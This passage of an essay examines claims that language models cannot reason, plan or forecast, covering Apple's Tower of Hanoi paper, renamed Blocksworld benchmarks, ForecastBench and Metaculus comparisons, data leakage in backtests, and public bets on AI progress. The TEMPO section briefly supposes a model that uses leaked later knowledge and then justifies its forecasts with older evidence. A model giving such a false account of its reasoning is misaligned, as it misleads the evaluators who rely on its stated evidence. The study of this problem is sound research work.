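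The public debate still focused mostly on the Tower of Hanoi. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that systems that can't manage eight disks won't deliver the scientific advances their makers promise. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he pointed out that conventional programs had solved the puzzle around 1957, and that the most popular rebuttal was a joke. According to the technology site The Decoder, Lawsen had Claude Opus 4 write the comment as a joke and was surprised that people took it seriously. The comment contained mistakes, but its objection about River Crossing is correct, and anyone can check it with a short program.

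### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably. This result refutes the claim that the models lacked a method for solving the puzzle. It is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that must have appeared many times in their training data.

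Shojaee and colleagues make the same point in their reply, and compare using code to a student asking for software in an integration exam. But the objection applies to their own test too. If the models know the method from training, asking for the full list of moves mostly measures whether they can carry out a known procedure without making a mistake. Chan granted that there may be a real limit on how many steps a model can carry out by hand, but argued that this is a very different claim from "language models cannot do generalizable reasoning".

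This also makes it less surprising that the algorithm in the prompt did not help, since a model gains nothing from being told what it already knows. To answer this criticism, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the less familiar Checker Jumping and again found no improvement. But the algorithm for Checker Jumping is a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, whereas the one for the Tower of Hanoi fixes every move in advance. Carrying out the search by hand can take many more steps than the solution has, so this failure doesn't show that a model can't follow a fixed procedure.

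### What survived the re-runs

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions and running each ten times. Gemini had little difficulty with two-seat boats, whereas the models Apple tested had failed with them at three pairs. The early failure at River Crossing was therefore specific to certain models.

Gemini also got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, but four seats allow a simple routine. One pair takes the others over one pair at a time and rows back after each trip, which makes 197 crossings. The hardest version was five pairs with three seats, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and that alone can make a graph with size on the horizontal axis misleading.

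For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted the model from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did even worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. The team concluded that output length alone does not explain the weakness. No single answer was long, and the same model had written almost 200 correct moves in a fixed format for the 100-pair crossing, which serves as an accidental positive control. But an eight-disk trial still counted as a success only if all 255 moves were right, so the experiment does not rule out accumulated errors.

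*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the length of the answer while keeping the puzzle at ten disks. It shuffles the disk labels so that a memorised list of moves is useless. The prompt gives an explicit rule for which disk to move at each step, and the model has to write only the first *c* moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and neither the number of disks nor the search for a strategy can be the cause. Apple's result therefore supports only a narrower claim, that the models tested could not reliably carry out a long exact procedure in writing.

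The claim is also dated. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse on nine puzzles, but one of the models it tests is again Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 14 months old by then. Bowman complained about this habit of testing old models in 2021.

### Blocksworld and the renamed blocks

The dispute over Apple's paper repeated an older one about planning. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published a collection of tests under the title "Large language models still can't plan". Its main puzzle was Blocksworld, a standard exercise in planning research. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes it, a hand can pick up, put down, stack or unstack one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The collection grew into PlanBench, whose Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three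 to five blocks.

A model might solve such problems because it has read many texts about stacking blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore added "Mystery" Blocksworld, in which the actions and relations have unrelated names. A plan depends only on what must be true before each action and what changes after it. Renaming changes neither, so a conventional planning program solves the same problems under either set of names. If a model's score drops, the familiar words must have been helping the model to some extent.

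Early models failed almost completely on the renamed problems. In 2024 the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and, according to Shojaee and colleagues, found a significant improvement. The study's title still stated that LLMs can't plan, but left open whether reasoning models can.

By 2025 the small PlanBench problems were too easy to separate the best models from conventional planners. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program validated every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced all names. The table includes two conventional planners, which had 30 minutes per task, and models added in a 2026 revision.

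| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) | Blocksworld only, normal / random (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 / 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 / 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 / 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 / 31 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 28 / 28 |
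| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 / 29 |

The planners' results show how difficult the tasks are, a comparison Apple's test lacked. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves 115 tasks unsolved, but one of the best planning programs leaves 126, so the model's failures are not evidence of a special weakness.

The results refute the general claim that language models cannot plan. They are also relevant to the claim about long procedures, because GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps in a lift-scheduling domain. A model with an error rate of 1% per step would have about a one in 35 million chance of producing such a plan. Lift plans are probably more repetitive than Tower of Hanoi solutions, so the two error rates are not directly comparable. But whatever limits the length of a correct answer is clearly not the same for every model and task.

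Random names still reduced the total number of tasks each model solved, by amounts ranging from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This loss does not show that a model only matches familiar words, since people would also find it harder to plan with meaningless names. Nor does a high score prove that the new names hid which domain a task came from. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld. If its success depended mainly on recognition, renaming should have hurt it more in the other four, but it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it never recognised.

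Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and in Blocksworld Gemini often just put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch. Conventional planners are still far ahead at finding the shortest plan. The difference between a valid plan and the shortest one also matters for Apple's test. Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that asked for the minimum sequence of moves, a much harder problem, although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. The prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

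Summaries of this literature can overstate or understate what current models can do. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) says that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both match LAMA, but in the results above only GPT-5 does. *Search, Fail, Recover*, from July 2026, still says that standard models reliably fail "beyond a few blocks", citing papers from 2023 and 2024. Yet *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without a harness on four PlanBench sets that include Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse without a harness, but reached 100% on three of the four sets with one.

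### Checks that fresh puzzles still need

A program can easily prevent some of these faults. Srivastava and colleagues run a solver on each new puzzle before any model sees it, drop the puzzle if it has no solution, and accept every valid answer if it has several. They also limit the puzzle's size so that the answer fits within the model's output limit. They estimate 12 tokens per move and allow eight disks for a model that can write 32,000 tokens and ten for one that can write 128,000, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning.

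Apple's eight-disk puzzle would pass all of these checks, and people would still disagree about what the failures meant. To settle that, a tester has to ask for the same knowledge in several forms, such as the full list of moves and only the next move from a random legal position. The shortest route from any position to a finished tower is unique, so a program can grade the next move, and the answer fits on one line whatever the number of disks. As a positive control, the tester also has the model copy out a correct list of 255 moves.

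If a model copies the list perfectly and gives the right next move 99% of the time, but fails to produce the full list, it has the method but loses its place over long stretches. If it handles the standard opening well but often gets the next move wrong from unfamiliar positions, it has probably memorised the usual solution, which supports the claim that it can't reason about the puzzle. If it can't copy the list, its failure on the full-list test isn't evidence about its ability to plan.

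Before the run, the tester should decide which of these results would count for the claim and which against it. The tester should also decide whether the model may write and run code, which can greatly affect accuracy. In BeyondBench, removing tools lowered GPT-5's overall accuracy by about 17% and that of the small GPT-5-nano by about 44%.

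## Live forecasting tournaments and the claim that models cannot match expert forecasters

Questions about events that have not happened yet are the purest kind of post-cutoff problem, because no document contains the answer when the model makes its forecast. A puzzle generator can produce endless new problems, but a solver can compute their answers in advance, which is impossible for a question such as who will win next month's election. Forecasting questions also bear directly on the claim, which many people held until recently, that language models cannot forecast as well as the best human forecasters.

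A temporally clean test also needs its claim and scoring fixed in advance. Organizers of human forecasting tournaments worked out rules for this long before language models could take part.

### Rules from human tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and won. It called its most accurate volunteers "superforecasters", and they are still the usual human benchmark in this field.

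One of IARPA's questions was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Scoring such a question fairly requires a date on every forecast and *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true. These rules must specify in advance, for instance, whether a collision between fishing boats counts as violent. IARPA's questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could earn a good score on events that were nearly certain. They also needed many questions, since an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten.

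The tournament used the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *y*)^2

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. (IARPA used the original version, which doubles these numbers.)

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but announces *p*. The expected score is

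*q*(1 − *p*)^2 + (1 − *q*)*p*^2 = (*p* − *q*)^2 + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the announcement, and the term before it is smallest when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for announcing 70%, 0.25 for announcing 50% and 0.30 for announcing certainty. Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts like this are called proper. Counting correct yes-or-no calls is not proper, because a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

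A proper score rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster wants a good average, but contestants often want to win. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set of questions that mostly depend on one election. An honest forecaster averages over both results, but a contestant who answers as if one candidate had already won has a much better chance of coming first, despite doing badly half the time. The best score among hundreds of entries therefore probably overstates the winner's skill.

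Brier scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate and always says 5% averages 0.0475. If half of the events happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate and always says 50% averages 0.25. Comparisons between people and models should therefore use the same questions.

### How backtests give away the answer

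Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often use a *backtest*, in which they ask the model to forecast past events as if it did not know the outcomes. But the model may have learned an outcome in training, or may find it through search, even when the search engine returns only pages dated before a chosen day. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Nobel laureate Nihon Hidankyo with results restricted to January–September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Date filters can miss later information because site owners update pages without changing the date, and because sidebars and comments show current news.

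Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine determines which ones appear. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began.

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much information from after the forecast date influenced models' forecasts. They used software to split each model's written reasoning into single claims, find the earliest date each claim could have been known, and estimate how much it moved the forecast. Their cleanest comparison used 827 questions that resolved after all three models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Later information accounted for 0.2% to 0.6% of the influence on forecasts when the models were only instructed to respect the forecast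 date, and 17% to 18.5% when they also had a date-filtered search. The method checks only written reasoning, so it would miss an outcome that a model used but didn't mention.

A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from its inclusion in the test, without search or memory. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, a reasonable question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can grade the question in 2025 only if the answer is "no". A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work this out. Paleka and colleagues found that this kind of deduction could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

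Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because journalists report what happened far more than what didn't. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this without knowing about the event. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly from such cues. Testers can avoid this bias by using only questions that people asked at the time and whose answers could already be verified, whatever they turned out to be.

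### Estimating how much leakage flatters a score

If some leakage is unavoidable, researchers might try to correct for it by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, as they have done with coding problems. This can fail for forecasts, because scores also fall as the model's training data goes out of date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four of them still did significantly better on the older half, even though they could not have memorised any outcomes. Outdated training data is probably a smaller problem with programming puzzles, whose solutions hardly depend on the news.

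The method's target is the average reduction in a model's Brier score that comes from leaked outcomes, over all questions that resolved before its cutoff:

*B* = average of (honest score − measured score)

The honest score is what the same model would have achieved using only legitimate information. Nobody observes this score, and researchers can infer very little about it from a backtest alone. If the measured average is 0.15, the honest average could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range. Researchers therefore need a reference from outside the backtest.

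Researchers can use the model's training cutoff to measure leakage. They sort the questions by the number of days between the resolution date and the cutoff. Accuracy from forecasting alone should change gradually from one date to the next, but the model can have memorised outcomes only from before the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there measures the leakage. This assumes that the published cutoff is right and that nothing else changes abruptly on that date. The method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and estimating leakage for much older questions requires further assumptions.

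Another reference point is a control model, as in the difference-in-differences method for coding problems. The control's training data must contain none of the outcomes, and its scores must vary with the age of the questions as the tested model's scores would without leakage. If the control is too weak to use recent knowledge, the method counts the tested model's use of that knowledge as leakage. The study found no significant leakage in a Qwen model when GPT-5 was the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

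The study also models how a leak affects a single forecast. Suppose the leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times as large as before, so the Brier score falls by

*b* · *w*(2 − *w*)

where *b* is the honest Brier score. If the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, *b* is 0.36. A half-remembered news story that moves the forecast to 70% cuts the score to 0.09, which is already three quarters of the gain from knowing the answer. If the honest forecast was 90%, the same halfway move saves less than 0.01. Leakage therefore helps most on surprising events, which are also the ones that best separate expert forecasters from ordinary ones.

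To check the method, the researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens that were identical except that one copy's news-style documents stated how events had turned out. The method found a jump of 0.052 at the right date in that copy and only 0.012 in the other. But the true average benefit of seeing the outcomes was 0.024, less than half the estimate. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model leaned towards "no" and did worse on later questions, which inflated the jump. The method can locate a leak, but the size of the jump can't reliably be used to correct for it.

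Four leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with other companies' models. But a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time found a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. Only 60 of the questions fell before that date, but jumps at dates without a cutoff were no larger than 0.048, so this one is unlikely to be due to chance. The results for the other models are less informative because the tests could have missed jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

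### Models trained only on old text

Another remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date, so that it cannot have memorised later events. This is expensive because each forecast date needs its own model, with a training cutoff before every event in the test. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* points out that such a model is too outdated to represent the one people want to evaluate. If it forecasts badly, the reason may be its age rather than a limitation that current models share.

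Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, tried to train a current model not to use information from after the forecast date. During training, the model listed dated evidence for each forecast and lost reward for any evidence from after that date. It earned reward for accuracy only when a whole batch of answers contained no such evidence. This reduced measured leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. However, the penalty depends on the evidence the model lists. One task was to rank companies by their stock returns in early 2020, and a model whose training data covers the pandemic could use that information to pick the winners, then justify them with reports from 2019. Low measured leakage therefore does not establish that the model based its forecasts on the older evidence it cites.

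### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

Live tests avoid these problems by waiting for outcomes. The best-known is the Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench* (2024). Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or forecast them, and software generates the other half from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. According to the institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, scoring begins after 14 days and a system joins the main leaderboard after 50.

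In the first comparison, in July 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was the company Cassi AI's harness, which searches for information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

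The human forecasts still dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. A fair test of the claim needs experts working as they normally do, on the same questions as the models and at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the age of its data and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

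Copying is a harder problem. ForecastBench shows forecasters the platform's own probability from ten days before the deadline, and the institute had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these numbers. In Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum author calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the number unchanged. ForecastBench converts an average Brier score into an index:

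100 × (1 − √score)

A constant forecast of 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. On the platform questions, copying the forecast given in the prompt scored 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 68.1 when they saw that forecast and 51.5 when they didn't. Most of their gain over a constant 50% forecast therefore came from the prompt, and they would have scored higher by copying the forecast they were given.

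The superforecasters got 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both added something. The evidence is modest, because none of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the market price after Dominus corrected for multiple testing. The superforecasters' advantage over the market was only 0.017 in Brier score, on 57 resolved questions. That advantage is about a third of the smallest leak the August method could reliably detect, so even a corrected backtest could not show whether a model matches the superforecasters.

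The margins were so small partly because about half the platform questions had market probabilities within five points of 0% or 100%. IARPA had excluded such nearly settled questions.

The index also shifts over time because the conversion depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, so only scores from the same day are comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026. By August, their index had fallen by almost five points, although their forecasts had not changed.

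### From 20 points to 0.26

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more closely matched comparison of people and models, now called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots answer the same questions over a few months. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It picks the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals don't answer, then combines each group's forecasts into one. If Metaculus picked the bots by their results on the shared questions, the bot team would benefit from its members' luck.

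On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to the actual outcome. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
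| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

In mid-2025 there was very strong evidence that models could not match expert forecasters. The questions were temporally clean, the bots' makers were competing for prize money, and the professionals' lead was too large to plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.00001, according to Metaculus). The bots had shown no visible progress over four seasons, but the intervals were too wide to conclude that models had reached a limit. By the next comparison, the gap had almost disappeared.

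Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average lead of 0.26 points for the professionals, with *p* = 0.935. The interval in the table is calculated from these two numbers. A high *p*-value does not show that two teams are equal, since a small enough test will miss almost any difference. To support a claim of equality, a tester must decide in advance how large a difference still counts as equal, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would pass and the summer result would fail, even though the summer average is closer to zero. The results from the two seasons do rule out a professional lead anywhere near 20 points.

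The result applies to the best bots working as a team. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer, they scored −12.1 against the professionals. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. The spring tournament shows how much elicitation contributes. Metaculus entered its own bots, which gave various models a standard prompt and a news summary, and for the first time none of them made the top ten. A researcher who tested only these bots would have found a larger human lead and could easily have attributed it to the models.

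### First and second place in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and AI systems on one leaderboard. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the cup has about fifty questions a season and that humans took the top two places in spring 2026. A system from the company Preseen came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second in September 2026, the first time an AI had won.

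*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that about two weeks before the tournament ended, a bot called laertes was first, a human was second, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. If those ten had been equally skilled, AI systems would have taken both top places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). The final result is therefore as consistent with equal skill as with a small AI lead, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't compete.

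A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, now thinks that this was probably true then and that models have since come close. Because his claim was about the models available at the time, he could update it without explaining away the new results.

### The price of waiting

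Results from live tests arrive late. The spring tournament began on 7 January 2026 and covered events up to May, but Wilson (2026) did not publish the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, until 2 September. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were winning "by a large margin". That was true of the published seasons, but the spring tournament, whose results would overturn the claim, had already ended.

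The models also become outdated before the results appear. The best of Metaculus's own bots that spring used GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by the time the results were out. The problem is worse for questions about the distant future. A forecast for 2030 can be clean, but by then few people will care how well a 2026 model did. Live tournaments can therefore test claims about forecasts a few months ahead, but they provide little evidence about longer-range ones.

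Finally, many questions depend on the same events, so a tournament contains less information than its number of questions suggests. If each pair of *n* questions has a correlation of *r* between its scores, the average is only as precise as one from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. The professionals and bots shared 99 questions in spring 2026. With a correlation of just 0.02, these would be worth about 33, and the interval would widen from between −4.9 and 2.4 to between about −7.5 and 5. More questions from the same months help only a little, because one war or election can affect them all. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods instead, which for a live test means waiting again.

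## Public bets and forecasts on what models would fail to do

People who say that models will never do something, or won't do it before a given year, are making a forecast. Their forecast needs resolution criteria as much as any question in a forecasting tournament does, but few people write them. Bets are the main exception, because both sides have to agree on what counts as winning before they put up money.

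### "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve"

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted a puzzle called A::B on X. He called it proof that GPTs have no reasoning ability outside their training set, according to the copy of his post in *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. The puzzle is a row of tokens, each of which is A#, #A, B# or #B. Wherever the # signs of two neighbours face each other, the player rewrites the pair. If the letters match, both tokens vanish, so A# #A becomes nothing. If the letters differ, the tokens swap places, so A# #B becomes #B A#. Taelin's example had seven tokens.

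Taelin claimed in *A::B Prompting Challenge* that the GPT architecture makes the A::B problem intractable at any scale. He offered $10,000 for a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens that would get an existing public model to solve at least 45 of 50 random 12-token puzzles (90%). The model could write up to 32,000 tokens but could not run code. Entrants posted a cryptographic fingerprint of their prompt before the deadline of 10 April and revealed the prompt afterwards, so nobody could copy an earlier entry.

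Leading models initially solved about 10% of the puzzles. According to *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, entrants passed 90% within 48 hours, and Taelin announced that someone had beaten the challenge. The models had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from better prompting.

The pass mark was strict enough to rule out luck in most cases. A prompt that worked 80% of the time would get at least 45 of 50 right only about once in twenty tries. A second prize, $2,500 for the cheapest working prompt, required only 10 of 12, which a prompt that worked 70% of the time would reach about a quarter of the time. One entrant for this prize posted the fingerprint in time and had the lower cost, $1.85, but ran the evaluation after the deadline. Taelin paid the entrant whose run cost $2.76. Under the rules, the prize went to the cheapest working prompt submitted by Wednesday,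 and the entrants disagreed about whether the evaluation also had to be finished by then.

### An exam set and graded by one of the bettors

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and it got a D. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not do much better for years. *AI Bet!* gives the terms. By 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI takes each exam once, and Caplan grades it as he would grade a student. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five exams, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an older one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

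Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he first suspected his own blog post had entered the training data, though friends assured him that it had not. Partly to settle that doubt, he then gave GPT-4 a newer exam (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). It scored 74 out of 90, and 50 was enough for an A. Barnett had graded the first exam himself and also given an A (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*), but he did not yet claim to have won the bet, which runs until 2029.

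The terms of Caplan's bet cover death, inflation and unfair grading, but not contamination. They don't require the six exams to be unpublished, although Caplan has put exams on his blog. An earlier bet, in which Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu took the side of slow progress, did address contamination. One way they could lose was if a model won an olympiad gold medal, but only if it was clear that the questions weren't in the training set, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

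The choice of examiner matters even more. In the same week as Caplan's second test, the economist Steven Landsburg gave GPT-4 questions from his own finals, and it scored 4 out of 90 (*GPT-4 Fails Economics*). A reader of his blog, commenting on *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), argued that Caplan's exam mostly rewards repeating Caplan's political views, which GPT-4 could have learned from his many posts. Whether or not that is fair, GPT-4 passed Caplan's exam and failed Landsburg's, so the truth of "AI can't pass an economics exam" depended on who wrote the questions. Caplan's bet avoids this problem by naming the professor, but it can't settle his larger claim that AI is overhyped, because an exam grade is weak evidence either way.

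### Five pictures and the word "compositionality"

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image models would master compositionality within three years. Compositionality here means combining the parts of a description correctly, such as drawing a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Vitor had written that truly solving this seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

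The terms were much narrower, covering five prompts with ten tries at each for the best image model available on 1 June 2025. According to a summary by Surge AI, a data-labelling company, Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one accurate image.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Scott Alexander declared victory in his image generation bet based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so the test used robots instead. An independent evaluation then found the pictures insufficient. DALL·E 3 and Midjourney failed the test in January 2024. Edwin Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports that nine of ten pictures of a cat in a top hat passed, but the models still failed to put bells on tails and lipstick on foxes. One prompt asked for a red basketball, and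 the graders had to decide whether an orange-looking one counted. A year later, a reader got four of the five prompts right with Imagen 3, using only four images each (*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*). Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, says that ChatGPT's 4o model finally won him the bet.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that compositionality was solved. The arithmetic supports him on this point. Suppose a model draws each prompt correctly only one time in ten, independently. Its chance of at least one good image in ten is

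1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

and its chance of managing that for three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. A model that fails 90% of the time would therefore probably win the bet, and nobody would say that it had mastered anything. The better models did far better than that on some prompts, but the terms did not require it.

### Odds on olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, published odds in February 2022 on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%, according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Neither expected it to happen. The stake was one "bit" of credit, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

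log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

The gold-level scores of July 2025 favour Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by two to one, but one event can't show that Christiano's 8% was unreasonable. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log2(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, over Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky noticed that the official challenge on which they based the bet required the AI to be open source before the contest, and he dropped that condition. OpenAI and Google had not released their models, so he would have lost on the same proofs if the condition had stayed.

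Yudkowsky and Christiano were less careful about the deadline. Yudkowsky had written "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the 2025 contest. In a discussion of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle on his version because it was more precise. One trader pointed out that under Yudkowsky's wording, a model could pass in December 2025 by training on that summer's problems.

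Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the single hardest problem. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the exam, but instead committed to using problem 6, with stated exceptions for some mixes of topics. No exception applied in 2025, and neither company's model solved problem 6, so Christiano would have won under the wording he tried first.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

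Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader bet at the end of 2024. If AI systems can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Marcus and Brundage write in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that a panel of judges will decide the outcome. At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

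Some of the tasks are fairly concrete, such as turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. But three require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so AI must complete at least one of these three for him to win. In a comment on the announcement, a reader objected that these three tasks demand more than human-level intelligence, since hardly any people can do them.

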